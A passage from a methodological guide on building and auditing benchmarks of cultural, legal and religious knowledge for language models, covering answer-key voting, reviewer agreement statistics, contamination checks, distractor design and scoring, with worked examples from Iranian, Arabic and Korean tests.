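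Graders need to know about this policy. FiqhQA's graders could mark an answer only partly correct for containing extra relevant information, which might include another school's view. Models can also gain credit under the policy by saying that scholars differ about everything. The test should therefore include rules on which the schools agree, such as the duty to fast in Ramadan, and deduct points for inventing a dispute.

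The Iranian advice service could use two of these methods. Most of its 150 religious questions can be multiple choice with the tradition named, since they test whether the chatbot knows each rule. Perhaps 20 should be written questions that leave the tradition out, as callers often will. *Ansari*'s published instructions show why these are necessary. They tell it not to declare one legitimate position definitively correct, but they also define it as an assistant in the Sunni tradition. Such an assistant might explain all four Sunni schools to a Shi'a caller and never mention her own school.

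## Writing questions on customs and social knowledge

A lawyer can check a question about inheritance against the Civil Code, but there is no such text for how many times a guest in Tehran should refuse a second helping before accepting it. The right answer is whatever most people there would say. To make an answer key, a test builder asks several local people and keeps the question only if enough of them agree. The builder should also record each person's age and where they live, because customs differ between generations and within a country.

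Fesenjan is an Iranian stew of walnuts and pomegranate. Cooks in Gilan, on the Caspian coast, usually make it sour, while many in Tehran make it sweet. If a test's builder asked five people from Tehran, they might all say it's sweet, and a model that gave the Gilani answer would be marked wrong. If the builder asked ten people in each place, and nine in Tehran said sweet while nine in Gilan said sour, the total would be an even split. A builder who hadn't recorded each person's region would then throw the question away, instead of writing two good questions that each name a province.

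### How many people to ask

A common rule is to ask five people and keep the question if at least four give the same answer. If a share p of the population would give that answer, the chance that the question passes is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table compares this rule with a stricter one, which requires 16 out of 20.

| Share of the population who would give the answer | Chance of passing, 4 of 5 | Chance of passing, 16 of 20 |
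|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 34% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

If five people answer each question, a custom that only half the population shares has nearly a one in five chance of entering the answer key as a general custom. With twenty people, the chance is almost zero. The Iranian advice service plans 150 questions on customs, so getting twenty answers to each would take 3,000 answers, or 100 people answering 30 questions each. These probabilities assume that the builder picks people at random. A group of friends from one university would agree more often than randomly chosen people would.

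### BLEnD: answers in people's own words

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions, including Iran, the same 500 questions about everyday life. Local people first proposed questions in six categories, including food, family and work. The team removed duplicates and any question that made sense for only one country, then turned the rest into templates, such as one about common snacks for preschool children.

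Five people from each place answered every question in their own words, giving up to three short answers each. They could also reply that the question didn't apply, that it had no specific answer or that they didn't know. The team replaced each "don't know" with a response from someone new, unless more than five people didn't know. One or two local reviewers then deleted answers that made no sense, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and counted how many people gave each answer.

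On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five, or 63.2%. The figure was 3.50 in South Korea, 3.21 in Iran and 2.78 in northern Nigeria. All five Mexicans named tacos as a popular street food, while kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips tied with two votes each in the UK. A low count doesn't always mean that people disagree, since someone who wrote "kebabs" might also have accepted fish and chips if the form had offered it.

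Only one of BLEnD's two versions uses the majority answer as its key. The other, the short-answer version, accepts any response that contains an answer given by at least one respondent. This is lenient, and more so for some places than others. The American key has an average of 4.38 answers per question and the Ethiopian key 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. That may explain a little of the gap between the models' average scores, which were 79.2% on American questions in English and 12.2% on Ethiopian questions in Amharic, but the models' weak Amharic probably explains much more.

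The multiple-choice version treats the answer with the most votes as correct and takes its wrong options from other countries' answers. It leaves out questions on which every answer got one vote. The software then makes a separate item for every possible set of three wrong options, so a question with ten suitable wrong answers produces 120 items. Of Iran's 3,699 items, 2,135 come from at most 92 questions on holidays and leisure. A model that gets one fact about the Persian New Year wrong could lose dozens of marks. Anyone reusing these items should average the results for each original question before calculating an overall score.

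Myung and colleagues also published details of who answered, which are worth checking before trusting the answer key. The 50 Iranians came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. All were under 50, 84% had a university degree, and only 8% had spent their whole lives in Iran. They could probably say what students in Tehran eat for lunch, but they are a poor group to ask about village mourning customs. In Azerbaijan all five respondents were under 30, and in Ethiopia all five were men.

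GPT-4, the best model in the study, sometimes relied on stereotypes. Asked about food in West Java, it frequently answered "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was. It also answered many questions about North Korea from a South Korean point of view. Question writers can base good distractors on both habits, using a famous local thing that is wrong for the occasion or the equivalent custom from a neighbouring country.

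### CulturalBench: votes on written options

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reversed this order in *CulturalBench*, having people write questions and answers before others voted on them. A writer described a custom from experience, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues, and a language model turned it into a four-option question. The writer could then revise the question to make it harder for GPT-3.5. After removing questions that weren't about a particular region, the researchers had just over 3,000 left.

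Five people from each country or region then voted on the answers. Each had to hold its nationality and have lived mainly there before the age of 18. They could choose several options, say that none was correct or say that they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five chose the same answer. This left 1,696 questions in English on 45 countries and regions. The average is about 38 each, so a score for a single country has a margin of error of up to 16 points.

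The vote removed more than 40% of the questions. Some were probably badly written, but others may have described real customs that only part of a country follows. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the team recovered some of these by taking questions where most voters had said they didn't know and sending them to a narrower group, such as people living in Wales. A test of Iranian customs could send such questions to Kurds or Baluch.

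Letting voters tick several options also showed that 142 questions had more than one right answer. For instance, people in China use spoons as well as chopsticks, so an answer key that accepted only chopsticks would give credit only for the stereotypical answer.

Chiu and colleagues produced an easy and a hard version of the test. The easy version is multiple choice, and OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on it. In the hard version, a model gets each option separately and labels it true or false, and the question counts as correct only if all four labels are right. Random guessing would score 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. o1 had the highest score of the 29 models on the hard version, at only 61.4%.

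Much of the drop comes from the scoring. A model that judged 88.5% of the statements correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get all four right 0.885⁴ = 61% of the time. The hard version separates strong models better, but its score doesn't measure the share of customs a model knows.

The human score is also hard to interpret. It is 92.4% for both versions, which would be unlikely if people had taken both. If it comes from the voters who made the answer key, it would almost certainly be at least 80% on the easy version, because at least four out of five of them had backed every answer. The score isn't comparable with BLEnD's 63.2% either, because people agree more readily when they choose from options than when they have to think of an answer.

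### Customs in conversation and in dialect

Most Arabic speakers use a regional dialect in daily life and Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) turns an existing test of Arab customs into ArabCulture-Dialogue, a dataset of 3,471 short conversations. Each is in both Standard Arabic and the dialect of one of 13 countries. A model reads a conversation, for instance about a wedding in the UAE, and chooses the most fitting of three replies.

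An OpenAI model drafted the conversations. Two native speakers from each country corrected them, translated them into dialect and checked each other's translations. During these checks, the team noticed that some correct replies were longer than the wrong ones or opened with a telltale phrase, so the speakers rewrote the options to match in length and tone. The dataset cost about $10,000.

In dialect, GPT-5 chose the fitting reply 94.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9%, and both did about as well in Standard Arabic. Only 40% of the conversations concern a custom specific to one country, and on these GPT-5 scored 92.4% in dialect, compared with 96.4% on the rest. The test therefore no longer separates the leading models well, though it still separates small ones. Ten models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 34% and 73% in dialect, where guessing would score 33%. Naming the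 country and region in the prompt raised the score of one of them, Fanar-1-9B, from 35% to 53%, but made no difference to GPT-5's score.

Speaking a dialect is a separate skill from recognising a suitable reply. In another task, the models continued a conversation in a named dialect, and a program called GlotLID identified the dialect of each reply. It labelled 50.5% of Gemini's replies and 45.4% of GPT-5's as the requested dialect. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI* accordingly reported that models produced the correct dialect in only about half of cases.

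That figure is almost certainly too low. GPT-5 scored 98.8% for Morocco and 90.8% for Egypt, but exactly zero for the UAE, Libya, Sudan and Yemen. Every other model with published results by country also scored zero for those four. Al Kautsar and colleagues explain that GlotLID's labels don't match the 13 countries. For example, it often labelled Emirati replies as Najdi, a dialect of neighbouring Saudi Arabia. Without those four countries, GPT-5's average rises to about 66%.

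The researchers also had GPT-5 grade the replies from 0 to 1, and it gave Gemini 0.92 and itself 0.96. These grades are probably too high, because in a translation task GPT-5 gave its own dialect translations 4.5 out of 5 and the native speakers' translations only 3.9. How well these models speak each dialect will remain unknown until native speakers grade the replies. The Iranian advice service should likewise have Persian speakers judge some replies to questions phrased the way callers talk.

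### When a government defines the culture

In November 2025, the UAE government's office for artificial intelligence announced the results of its AI in the Ring index, which compares models on Emirati culture. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gemini Named Most Culturally Aligned AI in UAE’s First-of-its-Kind Index*, 11 models gave 5,200 responses to over 400 questions in seven categories. A committee of Emirati experts judged the responses for accuracy, nuance and alignment with national values. HiDubai Focus' *UAE’s AI Office Announces Google Gemini as Top Model* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first, followed by GPT-4o, o1, Cohere's model and Grok.

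A government that plans to use chatbots in schools and public services has good reason to run such a test. It has authority over some of the answers, such as the meaning of a national symbol or the protocol for an official ceremony, but it has no more authority than families themselves on how they celebrate a wedding.

Because the third criterion is alignment with national values, the test measures whether a model endorses what the state wants it to, as well as whether it accurately describes what people do. If someone asks how young Emiratis choose whom to marry, and the accurate answer is that practice is changing, a judge who wants a model to uphold tradition might mark that answer down. Middle East Online's *UAE announces Google Gemini is now most culturally accurate AI* (2025) reports the responsible minister's view that national identity remains a priority as digital change accelerates,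 which suggests that the index is meant to promote a culture as well as measure knowledge of it.

A state may also leave customs out. Many Iranians jump over bonfires on Chaharshanbe Suri, the eve of the last Wednesday before the Persian New Year, although religious authorities have long discouraged it. One of BLEnD's Iranian respondents named the festival as a day when families gather, but an official committee might well prefer not to mention it.

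It is unclear whether the UAE office has published the questions or the judges' marks. Outsiders would need both, with separate marks for accuracy and values, to tell whether Gemini won because its answers about the Emirates were more accurate or because the judges preferred the values they expressed. The ranking also doesn't show how large Gemini's lead was.

### The anthropologists' objection

Asking the public instead of a committee doesn't satisfy every critic. Many anthropologists regard culture as something people argue over and adapt to the situation, so they distrust any list of fixed national traits. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, apply this view to what they describe as 20 hand-picked benchmarks, though their table lists 21. They identify six design choices that flatten culture:

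| Design choice | Benchmarks marked, of 21 | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on online platforms | 20 | Rural people and those without internet access |
| Letting a few annotators stand for a group | 16 | Differences of class, sex, age and religion |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey answers | 7 | People's reasons and circumstances |
| Treating a country as one culture | 6 | Minorities, migrants and ties across borders |
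| Assuming that people agree | 6 | Disputes within the group |
| Removing the context | 4 | The history and relationships behind a custom |

The table's marks are not very consistent. BLEnD is marked for treating countries as cultures, but CulturalBench isn't, although it also sorts its questions mainly by country. Neither is marked for assuming agreement, although both use votes to decide which answers count. The underlying argument is stronger than the table. BLEnD's Iranian respondents are a good example of the second problem, since none were over 50 and hardly any had always lived in Iran.

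AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead such projects from the start and local communities to help design the scenarios. They want test builders to record disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote, and to accept several answers where people differ. They also recommend observing how a model behaves in a realistic situation with competing norms, because a correct quiz answer may not show understanding.

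The builders of both tests had conceded part of this a year earlier. Myung and colleagues wrote that they don't claim to represent every speaker of a language, and that the most immediate next step is to recruit people from more parts of each country. Chiu and colleagues said they were limited by Prolific, which had fewer than 30 active participants from Bangladesh and, for most countries, couldn't select people by region or ethnic group. They offered the four-of-five rule and the option to tick several answers as ways to make a small panel more reliable. These measures help with careless votes and stereotypes, but they can't add the views of people who weren't on the panel.

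The best argument for fixed questions is that they make it possible to compare models. A test builder can put the same 150 questions to 40 models and repeat the test next year. Observing each model in realistic situations takes far longer and gives results that are harder to compare. Builders can also address much of the objection within a fixed test. BLEnD already publishes its vote counts, so anyone can see where people disagreed. For a question on fesenjan, a builder could give full marks only to a model that says the taste depends on the region.

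### A weak question and its repair

One of CulturalBench's sample questions asks what Bengali men traditionally wear for the Muslim festival of Eid. The options are a kurta pajama (a long shirt with loose trousers), a suit and tie, a T-shirt and jeans, and a sports team's kit. Only the first is South Asian, so a model can find the answer from the word "Bengali" alone. Chiu and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut with a program that never saw the questions and picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name. It scored 40.4% on the easy version, compared with 25% for random guessing.

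The wording is loose too. Bengalis live in both Bangladesh and India, and many in India are Hindus who don't celebrate Eid. "Traditionally" could refer to the present or to a century ago. A better version would ask, "What do most Muslim men in Dhaka wear to Eid morning prayers today?" and offer four garments that are all familiar in Bengal:

| Option | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A panjabi (the local name for the long shirt) with loose trousers | Eid prayers: the expected answer |
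| A sherwani, a long fitted coat | Weddings, where the groom wears it |
| A lungi, a wrapped skirt, with a vest | At home |
| A dhoti, a draped cloth, with a shirt | Hindu festivals |

To answer the question, a model now has to know which clothes suit which occasion. The builder should still ask 20 people of different ages in Dhaka and keep the question only if at least 16 choose the panjabi. Some older men in the countryside wear a lungi to prayers, so the builder should also ask people there before extending the question to all of Bangladesh.

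## Checking the questions and the answer key

A model can lose a mark because it doesn't know the answer or because the answer key is wrong. Test builders can tell these cases apart only by checking the test itself. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, to avoid paying people to sit a test that still contains unreadable questions.

### Independent review

*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) looked for mechanical faults in 14 Arabic datasets. Two open models marked every question out of ten for quality. Native speakers then reviewed any question that either model scored below seven, or on which the models' scores differed sharply. They discarded 436 questions (3.1%) from ArabicMMLU, a collection of school exams, and 41 (2.3%) from a test of Moroccan law. Across the datasets, some answer keys were empty or pointed to an option that didn't exist.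 Some questions referred to a missing table, and a few in a test of Arab customs treated a stereotype as the correct answer.

Someone who didn't write the questions should then answer each one without seeing the key. A reviewer who sees the keyed answer first may accept it too easily. A question may be faulty if the reviewer's answer differs from the key, or if the reviewer asks for a fact that the question leaves out. The reviewer should also be local. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a native Thai speaker found ambiguities and cultural biases in Thai exam questions that outsiders often miss, even with translation tools.

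Models' answers can help reviewers decide which questions to check first. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers gave models several statistics exams and reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. In one high-school exam, they found that the answer key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions. This method works less well for local customs, because every model may get a sound question wrong if none has learned the custom. Automatic warning signs also miss many flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had found to be flawed. The signs flagged only two to four of the nine.

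### Agreement between reviewers

Suppose two lawyers review the same 100 draft questions separately and decide whether to keep each one:

| | Lawyer B keeps | Lawyer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A keeps | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Lawyer A rejects | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 85 questions, but they would agree on many even if their decisions were unrelated. Lawyer A keeps 80% and Lawyer B keeps 75%, so by chance they would both keep 60% and both reject 5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

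κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two lawyers, κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A common rule of thumb is that values above 0.6 indicate substantial agreement. A low value can mean that the instructions were vague, that the questions were ambiguous or that a reviewer was careless. The best way to find out which is to review the 15 disputed questions.

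High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that the answer key is right, because they can make the same mistake. A kappa also measures agreement only on the task the reviewers did. The kappa of 0.92 in *MELAC* comes from the review of its translated questions, so it isn't evidence about the answer keys for Iranian law and religion.

An audit is hard to use when agreement between its raters is poor. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) judged less than 10% of a small sample of machine-translated Icelandic MMLU questions to be valid, but it also called its raters' agreement questionable, so other raters might have reached a very different figure.

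### When nearly all labels are the same

Kappa can be low even when reviewers nearly always agree. In the labelling study by Thellmann and colleagues, three labellers judged whether 100 Danish questions from citizenship and residence exams were culturally sensitive. All three agreed on 84 of the questions, but the kappa was only 0.25.

This was Fleiss' kappa, a version for any number of reviewers, which uses the average agreement between pairs. On the 84 unanimous questions every pair agreed, and on each of the other 16 one pair in three did. Observed agreement was therefore (84 + 16/3) / 100 = 0.893. But 277 of the 300 labels, or 92.3%, were "culturally sensitive". Two labels drawn at random from such a pool would match 0.923² + 0.077² = 85.8% of the time. The result is

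κ = (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.25

The Norwegian labellers, who were unanimous on only 65 questions, had a higher kappa of 0.44 because their labels were more evenly split. Comparing only the kappas would suggest that the Norwegian labelling was more reliable. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, is 0.88 for Danish and 0.60 for Norwegian. With two labels, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of either label, and this is only 0.14 for the Danish questions.

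The published totals for the Danish exams imply that 18 questions were labelled culturally agnostic by at least one of the three annotators, and only two by all three. Despite the low kappa, the labels are therefore good evidence that the exams are mostly about Denmark, but they are a poor guide to which questions are the exceptions. Reviewers of an answer key face the same problem, since most questions in a decent draft are sound. Builders should publish the raw agreement and the count of each label alongside any kappa.

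### Auditing a sample

Few projects can afford to have an expert check thousands of questions, but a random sample gives an estimate of how many are flawed. The professor who checked IslamicMMLU's law questions found fault with six of the 213 in the sample, or 2.8%. When a share is this close to zero, the simple margin-of-error formula works badly, and the Wilson interval is better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

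Of the 213 questions checked, 2.8% were flawed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. That would mean between about 50 and 240 of the 4,000 law questions are flawed. Counting only the three that the professor rejected outright gives 0.5% to 4%, or roughly 20 to 160 questions. These estimates don't cover the Quran and hadith questions.

If an audit of n questions finds no flaws, the flaw rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or about 3% for 100 questions.

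The interval allows for luck in which questions the professor saw, but not for his mistakes. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that using one reviewer limits how far the result generalises. A single reviewer can't tell whether he has misremembered a rule, whether a colleague would read a question differently, or whether he is stricter than other experts. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues encountered this last problem in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026). One native speaker graded each answer, and models scored higher on Egyptian prompts than on Iraqi ones. But the Egyptian and Iraqi graders differed in leniency, so the team couldn't attribute the gap to the models' knowledge alone.

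A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many flawed questions both reviewers have missed. Suppose the first finds six, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's six, so the second reviewer's five are probably about half of all the flawed questions, which suggests a total of ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because subtle flaws are hard for both reviewers to see.

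The flaw rate also depends on what the auditor counts as a flaw. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions from 15 Arabic test sets. For about half of the removed questions, at least two of the audit's judges found that the answer key was wrong. The audit removed 18.2% of MedAraBench, a medical test, whereas AlQadi and colleagues had discarded only 0.7%. The audits may have used different versions of the test, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The findings for ArabicMMLU are more consistent. Its builders found 96% of a sample of 100 questions to be correct, and AlQadi and colleagues discarded 3.1%.

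### Whose score is the human baseline?

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. It shows whether the questions are answerable and provides a comparison for the models' scores, but it depends heavily on which people take the test.

*KMMLU* (2024), by Son, Lee and colleagues, describes a Korean test built from national exams, mostly for professional and technical licences. It has one of the largest published human baselines, with real candidates' results for about 90% of the exams. The candidates averaged 62.6%, and GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 59.95%. Most of the licence exams required 80% to pass, according to the paper, so GPT-4 and an average candidate would both have failed most of them.

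The comparison has other problems. Some of the exams were open to anyone, while others required nine years of work experience. Son and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. They also chose test questions that people often got wrong. If the candidates' 62.6% covers the whole collection, they would have scored lower on the questions given to the models.

Applying an exam's official pass rules can reveal failed subjects that a high average hides. Hong, Kim and colleagues applied these rules to licensing exams for 14 Korean professions in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025). Most of these licences require at least 40% in every subject and 60% overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 of the 14 exams when allowed to reason at length. OpenAI's o1 passed ten, although its accuracy was slightly higher (78.1% against 77.7%).

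Published comparisons sometimes set human pass rates beside model accuracy, although a pass rate measures the share of candidates who pass and accuracy measures the share of questions answered correctly. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a test built from Polish national exams, uses pass rates as its human figure for professional exams. In 2023 the pass rate for the arts exams fell to zero, although the candidates presumably still got many questions right. The models' scores stayed about the same as in earlier years.

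A human baseline can be very large and still set a low standard. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compared 20 models with more than four million Brazilians who sat the 2024 university entrance exam, and all 20 beat the students in languages, humanities and natural sciences. This was a real achievement, but knowing more than the average school-leaver does not qualify a model to give legal advice.

*PerCul* (2025), by Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, comes closest to providing a human baseline for Iranian culture. Its 592 questions each follow a short story that hints at a Persian custom, object or institution without naming it. Iranians without special expertise, who could look up essential facts online but not use a language model, scored 93%. The best model of early 2025 scored 81.7%. The annotators the paper describes were all students aged 18 to 28, so older or rural Iranians might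 have done better on some questions and worse on others. Farsi and colleagues give no human score for Iranian law or religion.

The Iranian advice service could have three groups of people answer the questions. Ordinary Iranians would show whether the chatbot does better than a neighbour would. Lawyers and clergy who didn't write the questions would test the answer key. If they got only 75% right in their own field, many of the questions would probably be faulty. Afghans who read Persian but have never lived in Iran would show whether the questions need local knowledge.

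### Answering without local knowledge

If those Afghan readers scored nearly as well as the Iranians, the customs might be common to both countries, or the questions' wording might reveal the answers. Blind guessing on the service's 150 customs questions would score 25%, give or take about 7 points, so a score of 45% would need an explanation other than guessing.

An easier check is to show a model only the options, without the question. Acquaye, An and Rudinger did this in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024), with questions about everyday life in Ghana and the United States. Each question has four options: a good answer and a poor one from each country. For a question about where to save coins, the good answers are a piggy bank and a susu box, its Ghanaian equivalent. The poor ones are a wishing well and an *asanka*, a bowl for grinding food.

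When Llama3-70B saw only the answer options, it picked one of the two good answers 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the question raised this only to 92%. Without the question, it chose the Ghanaian and American answers equally often, at about 42% each. When it also saw the question, which named no country, it chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23%. Because the options contain clues to which answers are good, but not to which country's answer to prefer, the questions are a poor test of whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones but can still test which country it assumes.

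This check would miss the main fault in Proverbs-Quiz, a set of 370 questions in *MELAC*. Each question gives a Persian proverb and four possible meanings, and the wrong ones are the meanings of other proverbs, picked at random. All four options are therefore genuine meanings, and none stands out until the reader sees the proverb. After that, the answer can be obvious. One Persian proverb warns that when there are two cooks, the soup comes out either salty or bland. It means that a job goes wrong when two people are in charge. The table compares wrong options taken from other Persian proverbs with closer ones:

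| Meanings of other proverbs | Plausible misreadings of this one |
|---|---|
| Small amounts add up | Whatever you do, somebody will complain |
| A bad experience makes people overcautious | Work done in a hurry turns out badly |
| Somebody may be listening, so speak carefully | Two experts correct each other's mistakes |

A reader who has never heard the proverb can eliminate everything in the left-hand column. GPT-4o got 96.8% of Proverbs-Quiz right, about twice its score on Iranian law and religion, and the easy options probably explain some of that gap. GPT-4o may also know the proverbs well, since the builders took both the sayings and their meanings from websites. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored only 28.6%, so the options alone don't make the answer obvious to every model.

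To find out how often the options give away the answer, a test builder could translate the proverbs word for word and try the questions on people who know no Persian. If they scored 70%, the wrong options would need replacing.

Wrong options that are closer to the right answer make questions harder. The wrong answers that misled models most in *PerCul* were partly correct. In one story, a mother burns something fragrant and circles her daughter while silently praying. The right answer is that she burned *espand*, the seeds of wild rue, and one wrong option is that she lit an incense stick. Such options need careful review because they can easily be right as well. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found in *BenchMarker* (2026) that earlier repairs to English benchmarks made the questions harder but also introduced implausible wrong options and questions with several correct answers.

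### Looking for contamination

If the questions were in a model's training data, it may have memorized the answers. The simplest check is to search the web for their exact wording. This way, Balepur and colleagues found online 47% of TruthfulQA, a popular test of common misconceptions. Across the 12 benchmarks they audited, models tended to score higher on questions that were online.

Builders can also search for their questions in the web text that developers use for training, or ask a model to recall them. The two methods can give different results. Son and colleagues found that models couldn't recall KMMLU, and concluded that contamination was unlikely. Hong and colleagues later found 1.88% of its questions in a public collection of Korean web text. A model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it, so a failed recall test is weak evidence that the questions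 weren't in its training data.

New questions are the best protection. Hong and colleagues use only the latest round of exams for KMMLU-Pro, downloaded from government websites, and plan to replace the questions every year. None of the questions appeared in the same web text, as one would expect of recent exams, but later collections of web text may well include them. Replacing the questions every year also reduces the number that rely on outdated law.

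### Private or public questions

Farsi and colleagues kept their questions private because this makes contamination less likely. The questions still aren't entirely secret, since testing a company's model usually means sending it the questions over the internet. The main drawback is that outsiders can't find mistakes. BALSAM, an Arabic benchmark with 78 tasks, also keeps its test sets private, and AlQadi and colleagues criticise it for having no quality validation.

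Publishing the questions lets other people correct them, but corrections may come slowly. Son and colleagues made KMMLU public six months before finalising it and received only five reports of problems, though these led to changes in 741 questions. The team also reviewed the 35,030 test questions by hand, mainly for copyright, and found no further errors.

In their later audit, Hong and colleagues, who included KMMLU's lead author, found many more. GPT-4o labelled 7.66% of the test questions, or nearly 2,700, as faulty. Some gave away their answers, and others were ill-posed, unclear or had notation errors. The team also found that 5.36% of the test set was duplicated. Because some of GPT-4o's labels may be wrong, the team checked by hand the questions they kept for a smaller, corrected version. Models scored higher on questions that leaked the answer and lower on the other faulty ones. These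 effects partly cancel out, so a plausible total score doesn't show that the questions are sound.

The audit was possible because KMMLU was public. The advice service could get much of the same benefit by publishing a random 100 of its 500 questions and paying outside experts to check the other 400 in confidence. It could then compare each new model's scores on the two sets. If a model that gets about 60% right scored more than 11 points higher on the published questions, the gap would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that the model had seen those questions in training.

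## Scoring models, worked through on the Iranian results

Two teams can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores, because each has to decide which language to ask in, whether to offer answer options, and how to turn the model's output into a score. These decisions affect how far anyone can trust the Iranian results, including the finding that only one of 41 models scored above 50% in law and religion.

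### Language and answer format

A service whose users write in Persian should test models in Persian, as Farsi and colleagues did. Also asking the same questions in English helps separate weak Persian from missing knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in both languages. GPT-5 scored 79.2% in Persian and 80.6% in English, and no model's two scores differed by more than 2.5 points.

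The individual answers were much less stable. Depending on the model, 14% to 20% of the questions were answered correctly in one language but not the other, split about equally between the two languages. Each version ran only once, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. The models may also have searched the web. Since engineering is much the same everywhere, the results are evidence about the models' Persian, not their knowledge of Iran.

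Written answers are closer than multiple choice to what callers receive, but they are harder to mark. A script that looks for an exact match can reject a correct Persian answer over its spelling. For example, the letter *k* has separate Persian and Arabic computer codes, so two words that look nearly identical may not match. *TARAZ* (2026), a Persian short-answer test of cultural knowledge, standardises the word forms and then compares meanings as well as spelling. *TARAZ* reports that this method agreed with human judgements better than a language model judge did.

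Longer answers usually need a judge, so the marking scheme matters a great deal. *TUSI* (Karimi, Safayani and Basiri, 2026) uses questions from real consultations with Iranian lawyers. A DeepSeek model marked each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, practical usefulness, objectivity, clarity and completeness, and the overall score was the average of the five. GPT-5-nano averaged 2.94, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model given relevant legal texts with each question, averaged 2.86. Yet Gemma's answers were more correct (2.42 against 2.11), more useful and more complete. GPT-5-nano's overall score was higher because of its marks for objectivity and clarity, which are little help to a tenant if the answer gets the law wrong.

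### Reading a multiple-choice answer

With multiple choice, a tester can let the model name an option or can calculate which option the model finds most probable. Farsi and colleagues used the second method for the open models, which they ran on their own machines. The software adds each option in turn to the end of the prompt. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes:

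S(i) = Σ log P(token j | the prompt and all earlier tokens of option i)

The option with the highest total is taken as the model's answer. Every logarithm is negative or zero, so a longer option tends to have a lower total. Suppose one option is "void", a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another is "valid unless her parents object", five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The totals are −1.6 and −2.6, so the short option scores higher. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −1.6 and −0.5, so the long option then scores higher.

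The formula in *MELAC* doesn't divide by length. This would be harmless if the software added only the option's number, such as "3", but it is unclear from the description whether it added the number or the full wording.

For the eight commercial models, Farsi and colleagues used the other method, requiring each model to return a short structured record whose "best_answer" field could contain only one of the valid options. The two groups of scores are therefore not strictly comparable. Calculating probabilities always produces an answer, even from a small model that can't follow instructions, which may raise weak models' scores. But it leaves out any benefit from reasoning, and some of the open models, such as QwQ-32B, are designed to reason at length before they answer. Scoring a few open models both ways would show how much the method affects the results.

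MELAC's arithmetic results suggest how large such effects can be. For tasks without answer options, Farsi and colleagues showed each model three solved examples to steer it towards giving only the final answer, which a script then extracted. GPT-4.1 scored 25.3% on translated school arithmetic, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano scored 60.3% and 58.4%. The largest of the three models is very unlikely to be the worst at arithmetic, so the lack of written working or the extraction script probably lowered its score.

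GPT-4.1's arithmetic score also kept it out of first place overall. GPT-4o led with an average of 72.6% across six categories, against 69.0% for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 had matched GPT-4o's 73.1% in arithmetic, it would have averaged 73.0% and come first.

### What the 41 models scored

The table gives the results for some of the models. The combined column is the plain mean of the two test scores, so each of the 175 religion questions counts more than each of the 300 law questions.

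| Model | Iran-Law | Religion-Rules | Combined | Common-sense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.67% | 52.00% | 52.84% | 90.89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.67% | 53.14% | 49.41% | 87.57% |
| GPT-4o | 47.67% | 46.86% | 47.27% | 91.01% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (open) | 43.00% | 41.14% | 42.07% | 84.20% |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 36.33% | 24.57% | 30.45% | 86.02% |
| Llama 3 8B (open) | 32.00% | 33.71% | 32.86% | 69.23% |
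| Dorna (Llama 3 8B adapted to Persian) | 25.33% | 29.14% | 27.24% | 65.62% |

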